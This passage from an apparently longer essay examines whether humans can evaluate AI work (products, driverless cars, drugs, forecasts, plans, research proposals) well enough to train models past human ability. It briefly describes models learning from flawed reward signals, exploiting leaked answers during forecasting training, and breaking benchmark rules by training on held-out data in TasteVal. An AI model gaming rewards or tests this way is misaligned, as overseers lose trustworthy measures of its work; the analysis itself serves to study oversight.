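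Wentworth thinks that most products, including those in his own house, are more like supplements than Leike suggests. He and Christiano argued at length over portable air conditioners with a single hose. These machines blow hot air from the room out of the window, so warm air leaks in from outside to replace it. Someone standing in front of the machine feels a cold breeze and may never notice the leak.

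In the comments on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, Wentworth adds that he couldn't write down a test that a refrigerator would pass only if it was the best one for him. A mathematical proof that it was the best wouldn't help, because he couldn't tell whether the proof made the right assumptions about what he values. Another commenter pointed out that the difficulty has nothing to do with computing power, since if Wentworth had a formula for scoring refrigerators, he could score each one on sale and buy the one with the highest score. Writing that formula is a harder version of stating a theorem correctly in Lean, and nobody can do it.

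One commenter replied that a shopper with a few hours to spend just wants a refrigerator that makes life better, and it doesn't matter much if months of research would have found a better one. Almost any refrigerator in a shop is better than one the buyer could build. The commenter also said that learning more about popular products mostly reveals clever features that buyers hadn't noticed, rather than faults. Wentworth agrees that the disagreement is testable, but a proper test would require researching many products in depth, so for now both sides are arguing from examples.

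The reply explains why shopping works as well as it does, and it also applies to training, because reinforcement learning requires only a judgment of which attempts are better, not knowledge of the best possible answer. But a comparison covers only what the judge notices. Suppose a manufacturer can save $40 by fitting a refrigerator with a motor that lasts six years instead of one that lasts twelve. In the shop the two refrigerators look the same and one is $40 cheaper, so most people buy the worse one. A model trained on those choices would learn to design refrigerators with short-lived motors, even though every buyer preferred a longer-lasting one. A laboratory could expose the weak motor by running it continuously for months, but someone would have to pay for the test and wait for the result.

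### Driverless cars: counting deaths and counting injuries

For many physical designs the only convincing check is an experiment, and driverless cars show how long one can take. In 2013 American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, a research institute, calculated how far a driverless car would have to go to show that it was no worse. If deaths happen at random at a rate of λ per mile, the chance of none in n miles is

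e^(−λn).

For 95% confidence, the test must be long enough that a car only as good as human drivers would have at most a 5% chance of finishing it without a death. If λ is human drivers' rate of deaths per mile, the chance of driving n miles without a death is e^(−λn). Setting this to 0.05 gives n = 3.0/λ, or about 275 million miles when λ is 1.09 × 10⁻⁸. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

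A single death during the test raises the requirement to about 435 million miles. Even a car with a fifth of the human death rate would have a 45% chance of at least one death in 275 million miles, and so of failing the test.

Injuries are much more common than deaths, so counting them shows sooner whether driverless cars are safer than human drivers. Suppose human drivers on the same streets have four injury crashes per million miles, or about eight over two million miles. If driverless cars were no safer, the chance of their having two or fewer over that distance would be about 1.4%. Comparing deaths would take more than a hundred times as many miles.

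Waymo, the largest American operator of driverless taxis, has analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026. Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...* (2026) reports that the cars had 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The analysis is the company's own and depends on choosing a fair human comparison, but with so many miles the difference can't be luck. The same miles are much weaker evidence about deaths, because human drivers would have caused only about three over that distance at the 2013 rate.

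A good injury record can also hide a fault that hasn't hurt anyone yet. In November, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several of them drove into a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. According to Waymo, nobody was hurt, so these incidents would not show up in a count of injury crashes. The software also changes, and miles driven by an old version are only partial evidence about a new one.

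### Drugs: ten years for a verdict

A company has to test a new drug in people to learn whether it works, because inspecting the molecule isn't enough. There are usually three phases of trials. The first mainly tests safety in a small group, the second looks for signs that the drug works, and the third measures its effects in hundreds or thousands of patients. The Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, tracked drug programmes from 2011 to 2020. It found that 52% got through the first phase, 29% of those got through the second and 58% of those got through the third, after which regulators approved 91%. Together, these rates give an overall success rate of about 8%. The whole process took 10.5 years on average. Estimates of the cost of one approved drug, including spending on failures, range from about $1 billion to $2.6 billion.

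Companies had judged all of these drugs promising enough to test in people, but about 92% never reached the market. Some of those programmes ended for business reasons, so the figure overstates how often experts misjudged the drug. Even so, expert opinion before trials is a poor substitute for the trials. A developer who trained a model to design drugs and rewarded it only for approved ones would have to fund about 13 sets of trials for each success, and wait a decade for the reward.

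Trials also miss rare harms. If a drug causes liver failure in one patient in 10,000, a trial that gives it to 3,000 people has a 26% chance of including even one case. A single case might be a coincidence, so doctors may need years of ordinary use to notice the problem.

### Ideas arrive faster than tests

AI is making it easier to produce candidates for this kind of testing. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence that biologists adapted for editing genes. CNN reported in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) that nobody knew in early October what the system does. A computer can quickly confirm that a DNA sequence is in a database and resembles known ones, but biologists have to make the enzymes and test them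 in the laboratory to learn what they do.

The agents' share of the credit for the discovery is also disputed. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work his team had shared with Claude. Mestre didn't allege deliberate copying, but he suspected that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested.

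Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 American and British scientists for Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech. The scientists estimated that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. The researchers conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing. The shortage of testing isn't universal, though, since some backlogs shrank. The survey also records scientists' own impressions, and a longer backlog could partly reflect weaker ideas.

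### What makes a design checkable

People can check a design well when a bad one fails quickly and visibly, and trying again takes little effort or money. A program that crashes on its first test meets all three conditions. SymPy's imaginary points took little effort to test for but were easy to overlook. A drug that harms one patient in 10,000 meets none of the three conditions.

When failure is slow, people look for an earlier sign of it, such as injuries instead of deaths. But a design can improve the early sign without improving the real outcome. In the 1980s doctors gave heart attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, because patients with irregular heartbeats were more likely to die. Doctors could see within days that the drugs suppressed them. But when the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial compared two of these drugs with a placebo, 56 of 730 patients on the drugs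 died, against 22 of 725 on the placebo. Rewarding drug designs for steadier heartbeats would therefore have favored drugs that increased deaths.

Being able to repeat a test easily helps people find the cause of a failure as well as notice it. Wentworth imagines a product made by 100 workers, each responsible for one part, that fails on its only launch. People can see that something was wrong but have little idea which part to change. The worker who built one of the connectors, for example, can't tell whether it was to blame. If the company could easily repeat the launch and had a set of parts known to work, it could replace half the suspect parts at a time and find a single bad one in seven launches.

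## Can people check forecasts and plans before events settle them?

Checking a forecast takes no expertise once the event has happened. Predicting today whether regulators will approve a certain drug by 2030 takes knowledge of medicine and of the company's finances, but in 2031 anyone can look up the answer. So an AI model could learn to forecast better than any person, if its developers can wait for the results.

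### Scoring a probability

A careful forecast is usually a probability, and a single event can't show that a probability was right. If a forecaster gives rain a 70% chance and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been a good one. Forecasters deal with this by averaging scores over many questions. The most common score for a yes/no question is the Brier score,

(p − y)²,

where p is the forecast probability, and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. The 70% forecast scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry.

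Suppose the chance of rain really is 70%. A forecaster who says 70% will score 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21 on average. Saying 100% would average 0.30, and saying 50% would average 0.25. In general, if the forecast is p and the true chance is q, the average score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Statisticians call a scoring rule strictly proper if forecasters can get their best average score only by reporting exactly what they believe.

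Some reasonable-looking rules don't have this property. If the score were the distance between p and y, then for an event with a 70% chance, a forecast of 70% would average 0.42 and a forecast of 100% would average 0.30. A model trained to minimize that score would learn to exaggerate.

### The price in data

Luck makes Brier scores noisy, so telling a good forecaster from a slightly better one takes a lot of questions. Suppose two forecasters answer the same questions, their average scores differ by 0.01, and the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.1. Over n questions, the average difference has a standard error of 0.1/√n. For the gap to be two standard errors, a common threshold for ruling out luck, n has to be

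(2 × 0.1 / 0.01)² = 400.

Even then, the chance of a clear result is only about 50%, because luck is as likely to shrink the measured gap as to widen it. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 785 questions.

A gap of 0.01 is worth detecting. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench to compare AI systems with people, estimated in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that a gap of 0.017 was equivalent to about a year of progress in language models.

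The calculation also assumes that the questions are independent, but questions about the same period often aren't. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025) imagine someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025, with even odds on the presidential election. A forecaster who picks a winner and makes every other forecast fit that guess has a 50% chance of an excellent score. If forecasts are right or wrong together in groups of ten, getting 400 independent results could take 4,000 questions.

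Collecting this much data is feasible for questions that resolve in a month, but for questions that resolve in ten years, the first comparison can't be made until 2036. Asking more questions now would make that comparison more precise but wouldn't bring it forward. Training a model through twenty rounds of making forecasts and learning from the results would take 200 years.

### Training on questions that have already resolved

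Developers can avoid most of the wait by using events whose outcomes they already know but which happened after the model's training data ends, so the model should not know them.

*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* (Turtel, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) describes training a model with 14 billion parameters on 10,000 yes/no questions from Polymarket, a prediction market where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price works as a probability. The model saw each question with news headlines from before a chosen date, and its reward was the negative Brier score. A later version added 100,000 automatically generated questions. On 1,265 new questions, the average of seven forecasts from this version scored 0.190. This was better than the model's score before training (0.215) and that of OpenAI's much larger o1 (0.202), but still well behind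 Polymarket's prices (0.151).

The usual training loop, GRPO, divides each attempt's advantage by the spread of scores in its group. This helps when correct answers are rare, but it distorts probabilities, so forecasting models needed to be trained without it. Suppose an event has a 90% chance, and one attempt predicts 90% while another predicts 100%. The bolder attempt scores 0.01 better if the event happens and 0.19 worse if it doesn't, so the cautious attempt is better on average. But dividing by the spread makes these differences the same size, so training favours the bolder attempt nine times out of ten. In Turtel and colleagues' experiments, 39.3% of forecasts from a model trained with the division were below 10% or above 90%, compared with 7.9% without it.

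Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found the same distortion in *AlphaBet*, and also got more training out of each event. Their model searched for news and made forecasts on several dates before an event, and all of these were scored against the eventual outcome. This turned 1,028 events into 3,965 forecasting tasks. The model's Brier score fell from 0.731 to 0.626, compared with 0.668 for a model trained on one date per event. This version of the score covers questions with several possible answers and runs from 0 to 2, so it isn't comparable with Turtel and colleagues' figures. The extra dates helped most with forecasts made more than two weeks ahead.

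Larger models improve too. In *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* (2026), the forecasting company Mantic trained OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b on about 10,000 questions. On a scale where answering 50% to every question earns 0 and perfect foresight earns 100, its score rose from 38.6 to 45.8, slightly above the best general-purpose models in the comparison.

### When the answers leak

Training on past events works only if the model can't find out what happened. Paleka, Goel and colleagues describe several ways it can, including by logic alone. For example, someone might have asked in 2021 whether Queen Elizabeth would live to be 100. If a model gets this question in 2025 and has evidence that its answer will be graded at once, it can deduce that the answer is no, because she would not have turned 100 until 2026. In one published set of questions, at least 3.8% had resolved early in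 this way, and in another at least 10% were trivial for a similar reason.

Search engines can also leak later information. The researchers searched for "jan 6" among pages from before 2020 and got results about American politics, although the date meant little in politics until the Capitol riot in 2021. Some pages had the wrong date, and others were old but ranked highly because of later events. A developer's stated knowledge cutoff doesn't guarantee that a model knows nothing later, either. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't help, because models can't reliably judge which of their knowledge dates from after the cutoff (*All Leaks Count, Some Count More*, 2026).

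A leak makes a model look better in a test than it is, and in training it can also reward the model for recalling outcomes or guessing why somebody chose the question. The model then gets better at these skills, which don't help it forecast events that are still open. The order of training questions matters too, because a model trained on the result of an election can use it to answer a later question about who won the primaries.

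Careful studies guard against these problems. Turtel and colleagues showed the model each question only once, in date order, because repeated passes taught it what had happened. Ye and colleagues used only events from after their base model's public release. The safest method is to train on questions that are still open and give the reward when they resolve, as *FutureWorld* (2026) did over eight consecutive days. This rules out leaks, but training again has to wait for events to settle the questions.

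### Models against the best human forecasters

Superforecasters are people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from them. Cassi AI's top-ranked system was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets and similar platforms.

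The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions for this comparison in 2024, and it uses a statistical adjustment to compare superforecasters with systems that answered different questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that those superforecasters worked largely alone and seldom updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams. Good Judgment provides superforecasters' predictions to clients, so it has an interest in the result of the comparison, but the institute itself acknowledges that the adjustment gets less reliable with time.

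A more serious worry is that a system can do well by copying the current market price, which ForecastBench shows to entrants. Dominus (2026) checked 527 forecasters in August and found that none, including the superforecasters, reliably beat the price they were shown, after allowing for the number of tests. A system may therefore need to do little more than repeat the market price to match superforecasters on these questions.

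Newer evidence comes from the forecasting platform Metaculus, which recruits professional forecasters each season. Wilson (2026) reports in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best bots by 0.26 points per question, far too little to rule out luck. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, the gap had been 20 points. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot. On questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems are about level with the best people. The method should not limit them to human ability, because forecasts are scored against events rather than people's judgments.

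### Consistency: a check that needs no waiting

People can find some bad forecasts before anything happens by comparing related ones. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) gives the example of a model that puts Argentina's chance of winning the World Cup at 50%. To be consistent, the model must also give Argentina at least a 50% chance of getting through the group stage. If it gives 40%, a reader who knows nothing about football can tell that at least one of the forecasts is wrong, but not which one.

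Such checks also work on systems far better than people. The researchers tested Leela Chess Zero, a superhuman chess program, on positions with no pawns and no castling, where rotating or mirroring the board can't affect who wins. The program's evaluations of the original and transformed boards usually agreed, but in one case a player's estimated chance of winning changed by 69%, which a beginner could see was a mistake.

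*Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2024) measures an inconsistency by the profit a trader could guarantee from it. Suppose a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans a 60% chance each of winning the same election. A trader could sell the model a contract on each party for 60 cents, with each contract paying $1 if that party wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1. Across the models tested, results on one check of conditional probabilities had a correlation of 0.92 with Brier scores on questions from forecasting platforms. Other checks were much less informative, and part of the correlation may arise because better models are both more consistent and more accurate.

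Passing the checks doesn't make a forecast accurate. If one forecaster gives a candidate a 90% chance and the opponent 10%, and another reverses the numbers, both are consistent, but at least one is badly wrong. A model that answers 50% to everything also passes several of the checks, even though its answers don't depend on the question. When the researchers adjusted a model's forecasts to agree with each other, the forecasts became more consistent on the checks used for the adjustment, but didn't reliably improve on other checks or in accuracy.

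Correcting an inconsistency can make a forecast worse. Suppose a model gives an event 90% and its opposite 30%. Lowering both by 10 points, so that they add up to 100%, gives 80% and 20%. If the event then happens, the original 90% was the better forecast. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) improved both consistency and accuracy by training a second model to read the reasoning behind conflicting forecasts and reconcile them. The reasoning contains information about which forecast to trust that the numbers alone lack.

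Training on outcomes seems to help consistency more than enforcing consistency helps accuracy. *OpenForecaster* reports that training a model on questions made from news articles reduced overall inconsistency in its forecasts for 2025 to 2028 by 15%, by the trading measure. But the forecasts became 46% worse on the simplest check, that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 100%.

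### Forecasts years ahead

There is little evidence about how well people forecast over long periods. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts to predict risks from AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025 and finds that the two groups were about equally accurate overall.

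That result does not rule out a substantial difference. With the standard deviation of 0.1 assumed earlier, 38 questions can reveal only gaps of about 0.03 or more. The institute estimates that language models take nearly two years to improve by that much. The questions also cover three years at most, while the tournament was mainly about much longer periods.

A good record on ordinary questions may not carry over to unusual ones. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, notes that in the summer top forecasters, human and AI, gave a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize problems in 2026. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed in September, and Alpöge found a proof of the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November. Events with a 5% chance do happen, so one miss proves little. But Alexander says forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year, and repeated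 errors in the same direction are harder to explain as luck.

### Plans: the rivals never get a score

Choosing a plan means comparing forecasts of what would happen under each option. People can later score only the forecast for the option they chose. If a company picks one of five strategies and its profits rise by 4%, nobody learns whether another would have raised them by 10%. A manager who approves ten proposals out of a hundred can count how many of the ten succeed, but not how many of the other ninety would have succeeded.

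This is a problem for the training loop, which compares several attempts at the same task. A company can't go back to January and try the other four strategies. With a single attempt, the group's average equals that attempt's score, so the difference between them, the attempt's advantage, is zero and the model learns nothing. Developers could instead compare the result with a prediction of how the year would have gone otherwise, but then the training signal would be only as good as that prediction.

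Past outcomes don't reliably show what a plan causes, because the reasons people chose the plan may also have affected the outcome. Alexander gives the example of asking whether the economy will be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026. A bad economy might make them win and then continue, so the forecast "if they win, the economy will be bad" could be accurate without the Democrats doing any harm. A forecaster could try to allow for this by also conditioning on the state of the economy, wars and whatever else might matter, but Alexander knows of no studies of how well that works.

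Forecasts can also change what people do. If a city strengthens its flood defences because a model predicted a flood, and the streets then stay dry, the prediction counts as wrong.

The Forecasting Research Institute is using Freeciv, a strategy game, to get around some of these problems. Researchers can load a saved game, change one decision and play on many times to see what each alternative would have led to. This could show whether models that forecast well can also identify which decision causes which result, but not whether that skill carries over from a game to a government. Small, repeatable decisions can be tested in a similar way in the real world. For example, a company can try two prices in randomly chosen towns. Even then, it takes about 200 trials of each plan to distinguish one that works 60% of the time from one that works 50% of the time.

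Some plans are too dangerous to let fail even once. A low score is no use if the failure has already destroyed the company or killed the people who would have given the score. Outcomes are especially misleading when disasters are rare. A plan with a 1% chance of catastrophe each time it is used has a 61% chance of going well fifty times in a row, and the model would be rewarded each time for choosing it.

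### Grading the plan later

A more hopeful view is that many tasks are hard to check only at first. A manager may be unable to tell whether a strategy memo is good when it arrives. Six months later, some of its predictions have come true or failed, and the decisions based on it have had results. AI companies already receive some delayed feedback, such as complaints from users weeks after a conversation, and could collect more by having the model arrange to check back with users after six weeks.

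This seems right for a lot of ordinary work and requires little new technique. The delay limits how often a model can learn from its latest attempts, but it doesn't limit how many attempts developers can grade. If a model writes 10,000 memos today, developers could have 10,000 grades in six months. They could also require every plan to include dated predictions, including what should happen early if the plan is working. Developers can properly score those predictions, even though they can't properly score the plans that were rejected.

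A delayed grade still covers only the plan that somebody carried out, and it comes too late if the plan's first failure is a disaster. It also requires events to eventually show whether the plan was good. Two years after a research group chooses an approach to a hard problem, experts may still disagree about whether it was a good choice, with no outcome to settle the question.

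## Can people judge research better than their own?

Scientists usually have to judge research by reading it, years before anyone knows how useful it will be. In *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*, Leike offers evidence that they can do this from NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. He estimates that a paper there takes more than 1,000 hours to write and about 12 to review, with four reviewers spending three hours each. Yet when two committees reviewed the same papers separately, they agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject.

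The comparison of hours makes the reviewers look slightly better than they are, because authors spend much of their time running experiments, while reviewers normally trust that the reported results are real. Whether 77% is impressive depends on how often the committees would have agreed by chance.

### Two committees, one paper

The 77% comes from 2021, when the organisers picked a tenth of the submissions at random and gave each one to two committees, without telling the committees. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports results for 882 papers. One set of committees accepted 206 papers and the other accepted 195, but only 99 papers were on both lists.

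Since both sides rejected most papers, they would often have agreed even by drawing lots. Two committees that each accept a share a of papers at random will agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)².

The average acceptance rate was 22.7%, so the agreement expected by chance was 64.9%. Cohen's kappa, a common correction for chance, rescales agreement so that chance scores 0 and perfect agreement scores 1. The observed agreement was 77.0%, so kappa is (0.770 − 0.649) / (1 − 0.649), or 0.34.

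The conference had run a smaller version of the experiment in 2014, which Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, revisited. The results were much the same:

| Year | Papers | Agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa | Accepted papers that the other committee rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | 166 | 74.1% | 61.3% | 0.33 | 49% |
| 2021 | 882 | 77.0% | 64.9% | 0.34 | 51% |

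The 2021 figure counts 118 papers as agreements because their authors withdrew them after seeing the first reviews. This is reasonable, since most of those reviews were probably negative, but leaving the papers out lowers agreement to 73% and kappa to 0.31.

Leike thought the committees' agreement was remarkable partly because people who rated model answers for OpenAI agreed only 70% to 80% of the time. If those raters were choosing the better of two answers, they would agree 50% of the time by chance, and their kappa would be 0.4 to 0.6, which is higher than the NeurIPS committees' kappa.

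The two committees still agreed more often than they would have by chance. A paper had a 49% chance of being accepted by one committee if the other had accepted it, and a 15% chance if the other had rejected it. Beygelzimer and colleagues asked senior reviewers to look at the papers on which the committees had disagreed, and 48% of the responses described a borderline paper. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had missed.

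There is no clear sign that reviewing has become more erratic since then. *The Review Lottery* (Huang, 2026) used public scores from ICLR, another large conference, to simulate second committees for 2017 to 2025. The simulated committees disagreed on 20% to 25% of papers, with no robust trend. This is one researcher's exploratory estimate, and when Huang tested the method against the 2021 experiment, it made committees look somewhat more consistent than they were.

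### Averaging out the noise

Disagreement between reviewers need not ruin a training signal. If their errors are random, developers can collect more reviews and average them. Cortes and Lawrence estimated how much this might help by splitting each score into three parts:

score = quality of the paper + leniency of the reviewer + this reviewer's opinion of this paper.

The variances of the three parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. After a correction for leniency, about half of the remaining variation was therefore opinion that other reviewers didn't share. With k independent reviewers, the share of variation in the average score that reflects quality would be

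1.28 / (1.28 + 1.27/k),

which is 50% for one reviewer, 75% for three and 91% for ten.

The formula seems too optimistic. With three reviewers per committee, it implies a correlation of 0.75 between two committees' average scores, but in 2014 the correlation was 0.55. One possible reason is that reviewers on the same committee discuss the paper and bring their scores closer together. Huang points out that a model like this then wrongly counts their agreement as information about quality.

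"Quality" in the formula also means only whatever reviewers' judgments have in common. Cortes and Lawrence warn that two committees could agree perfectly by accepting the papers with the most references. Adding reviewers would not remove a mistake they all share, and a model trained on their scores would learn it.

### Picking out the best papers

Training a model to do better research than people requires judges who can recognise unusually good work, which is the task the NeurIPS reviewers did worst.

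Leike also mentions that committees agreed 94% of the time about which papers deserved a talk or a "spotlight", the conference's two highest ratings. That figure is almost entirely due to chance. Among the 882 papers, one set of committees gave these ratings to 29 and the other to 25, and only three papers were on both lists. Picking 29 and 25 papers at random would also produce about 94% agreement, because most papers would be on neither list. The overlap of three is more than the 0.8 expected from random picks, but most of the papers on each list were missing from the other. Some of this disagreement may be because organisers chose papers for talks partly for their broad appeal.

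Cortes and Lawrence also counted the citations that the 2014 papers had received after seven years. Among the 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among 680 rejected papers they could trace, the correlation was 0.22. The most cited rejected paper had more citations than all but two of the accepted papers. Cortes and Lawrence concluded that the reviewers identified poor papers well but were bad at recognizing good ones.

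Citations are a crude measure of quality, since a sound paper on an unfashionable subject may get few. Comparing only accepted papers also makes any correlation harder to see, because their scores are all fairly high. But the same difficulty would arise with a model whose work is already better than most human papers, since its attempts would all be near the top of the reviewers' scale.

Among accepted papers, reviewers' confidence in their own reviews was the best predictor of citations, with a correlation of 0.25. Cortes and Lawrence suspect this is because clear writing makes reviewers more confident and makes a paper easier for others to use.

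### Mistakes planted in papers

Two committees can agree that a paper is good because both missed the same mistake. Medical journals have measured how often reviewers miss mistakes by adding some to papers on purpose. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and colleagues at the *British Medical Journal* added eight weaknesses to a paper that the journal was going to publish and sent it to 420 reviewers. Those who replied found an average of two of the eight.

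Sara Schroter and colleagues ran a larger study at the same journal in 2008. They gave about 600 reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors and five minor ones. On average, reviewers found 2.6 of the nine major errors in the first paper. The researchers then trained some of the reviewers, but this had little effect. The averages for the next two papers were 2.7 and 3.0.

These results make reviewers look worse at deciding whether to accept a paper than they are, because a reviewer doesn't need to find every error to reject one. Finding three of nine major errors is reason enough. The results are more worrying for an otherwise good paper with a single serious error. If each reviewer has a 29% chance of finding it, three reviewers working independently will all miss it 36% of the time. Rejecting bad papers may therefore be much easier than confirming that an impressive one is sound.

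These were ordinary errors of method, such as a biased way of assigning patients to treatments, and the reviewers were qualified to recognise them. The studies don't measure how well people detect mistakes in work they couldn't have done themselves, but it would be surprising if people were better at that.

### Research that ends in a number

Researchers can sometimes use a test to see whether an idea worked, without a reviewer's judgment. Suppose they want to make a model less sycophantic (less inclined to tell users what they want to hear) and have a test that measures sycophancy. They can try an idea, run the test again and see whether the score improves.

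People have to decide beforehand how to measure sycophancy, though they don't have to predict from reading a proposal whether it will work. A method can score better on that measure without reducing sycophancy itself.

Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured how well models choose experiments. They wrote eight AI research tasks that a program can score, such as selecting training data for a language model. To keep programming skill out of the comparison, they had a fixed AI model write and run the code, while a "Researcher", either a person or the model they were testing, described the experiments and interpreted the results. Each Researcher had 40 hours of computing on one H100, an AI chip. The final score came from test data that the Researcher never saw.

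The researchers recruited 24 experts, at least two for each task, and used the best human attempt as the standard. A model would count as twice as efficient if it reached the expert's score in 20 hours of computing when the expert had needed 40. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The model is probably better than these experts at this kind of work, though how much better is uncertain. The comparison was also somewhat strict, since it compared the model's average over several runs with the best human attempt.

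A model can still raise its score by breaking the rules, so Jaffe and Sherburn had an AI auditor look for runs that did, and they checked by hand every case it flagged. The most common violation was training on data meant only for checking progress. They found no violations in the final submissions of the leading models.

Jaffe and Sherburn chose the problems for the Researchers, and deliberately picked ones with quick, reliable feedback. So the result shows that a model can beat experts at finding good experiments when a program can score the outcome, but not whether people would have recognised the model's experiments as better by reading its plans.

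### Research proposals judged by reading

In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well people could judge research that nobody had yet carried out. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals for AI safety research, and ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored them from 1 to 5. Four of them scored each proposal, first alone and then after discussing it in pairs.

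At first, when one researcher preferred one of two proposals, another shared that preference 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. To get a usable benchmark, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs where a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two proposals at least two points apart. They estimate that other researchers agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time on the 92 remaining pairs.

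The best model at the time, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the chosen answers on 60% of the pairs, and most of the others did about as well as chance. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten percentage points, so small differences between models mean little.

Models gave too much weight to how well each proposal answered its particular question, although they were instructed not to, and this may explain part of the shortfall. Fable 5 reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions, which is one reason Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap.

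The benchmark's answers are expert opinions, so 60% measures agreement with researchers, which may not be the same as being right. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, each expert picks it with probability q, and their mistakes are independent. Then two experts agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². Agreement of 77% implies that q is about 0.87, so a judge who was always right would match the benchmark on only about 87% of pairs. For the original unfiltered judgements, q would be about 0.62. If experts make the same mistakes, their accuracy could be lower than these estimates.

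The researchers also had little time, about six minutes to score each proposal and four to discuss it. A commenter on the LessWrong version of *TASTE* doubted that this was enough to form a considered opinion, which seems fair. Baig and colleagues reviewed recordings of the discussions and found that 17% of disagreements arose because somebody had misread the proposal, and 9% because somebody didn't know about earlier work. More time would help with those. But 23% came from different expectations about matters such as whether a technique would work, which only an experiment could settle. Another 21% came from researchers weighing importance, novelty and feasibility differently, which even an experiment might not settle.

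Research proposals can also be judged against what the field does later. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares more than 90,000 AI-written proposals, based on research available in 2025, with what researchers in the same fields published in 2026. The proposals covered similar topics and methods but seldom the specific approaches that people pursued. By this standard, an idea better than anything the field tried would count as a miss. To check for that, experts rated proposals without knowing who had written them, and they rated the ideas that matched no human paper lowest. That suggests most of these ideas were weaker, although the experts were again judging them by reading.

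Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, do not assume that researchers chose their next steps well. They recorded cases where models preferred a different next step from the one a paper's authors had proposed, and found that several models shared some of these preferences. Somebody would have to carry out both projects to learn whose choice was better.

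### Three kinds of research

How well people can judge research depends a great deal on what kind it is. Research that aims to raise a number is the easiest to judge, because a judge only has to look at the number, provided that it measures the right thing. Jaffe and Sherburn's tasks are of this kind, as is much of the work of making AI models more capable.

Most science is less clear-cut. Researchers run an experiment, propose an explanation, and use it to predict the result of the next one. A judge has to decide whether the experiment was well designed and whether the explanation fits the results. The judge can get either wrong, but later experiments will expose many of these mistakes. AI safety research has an advantage over biology or psychology because researchers can read and change every number inside a model, and rerun an experiment in hours.

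Conceptual research, such as an argument about how future AI systems might deceive their developers, is the hardest to judge because it offers no prediction to test and no proof to check. Readers can only judge whether it is convincing, and people have a poor record of reaching agreement that way in philosophy or politics. A conceptual idea can become testable later. General relativity began as a conceptual advance, but it also explained a small drift in Mercury's orbit that Newton's theory could not.

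AI safety needs some conceptual work, because developers can't safely find out whether a system is dangerous by releasing it. They have to argue from tests on other systems. Engineers make similar arguments about rockets and nuclear reactors, but they can extend well-tested theories.

### Judging the process instead

People can also decide whether to trust work they can't follow by looking at how it came about. Most people who want to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate would look at who wrote it and whether other physicists recommend it, rather than learn string theory and check it themselves. Similarly, software maintainers accepted more changes from AI agents with a good record.

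People can rely on research better than their own by looking at the researcher's reputation or methods, but both are a weak basis for training. If the judge goes by the model's reputation, every attempt at a task gets the same score, so the model learns nothing. A judge could instead score how each attempt was carried out, for example whether the model wrote down its prediction before running the experiment. Those scores would differ between attempts, but careful methods don't guarantee a good idea.

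### Would human research fail too?

Leike also argues in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* that if alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, human researchers would be in trouble as well. Somebody who solved the problem couldn't convince anyone else, and every AI developer would have to find its own solution.

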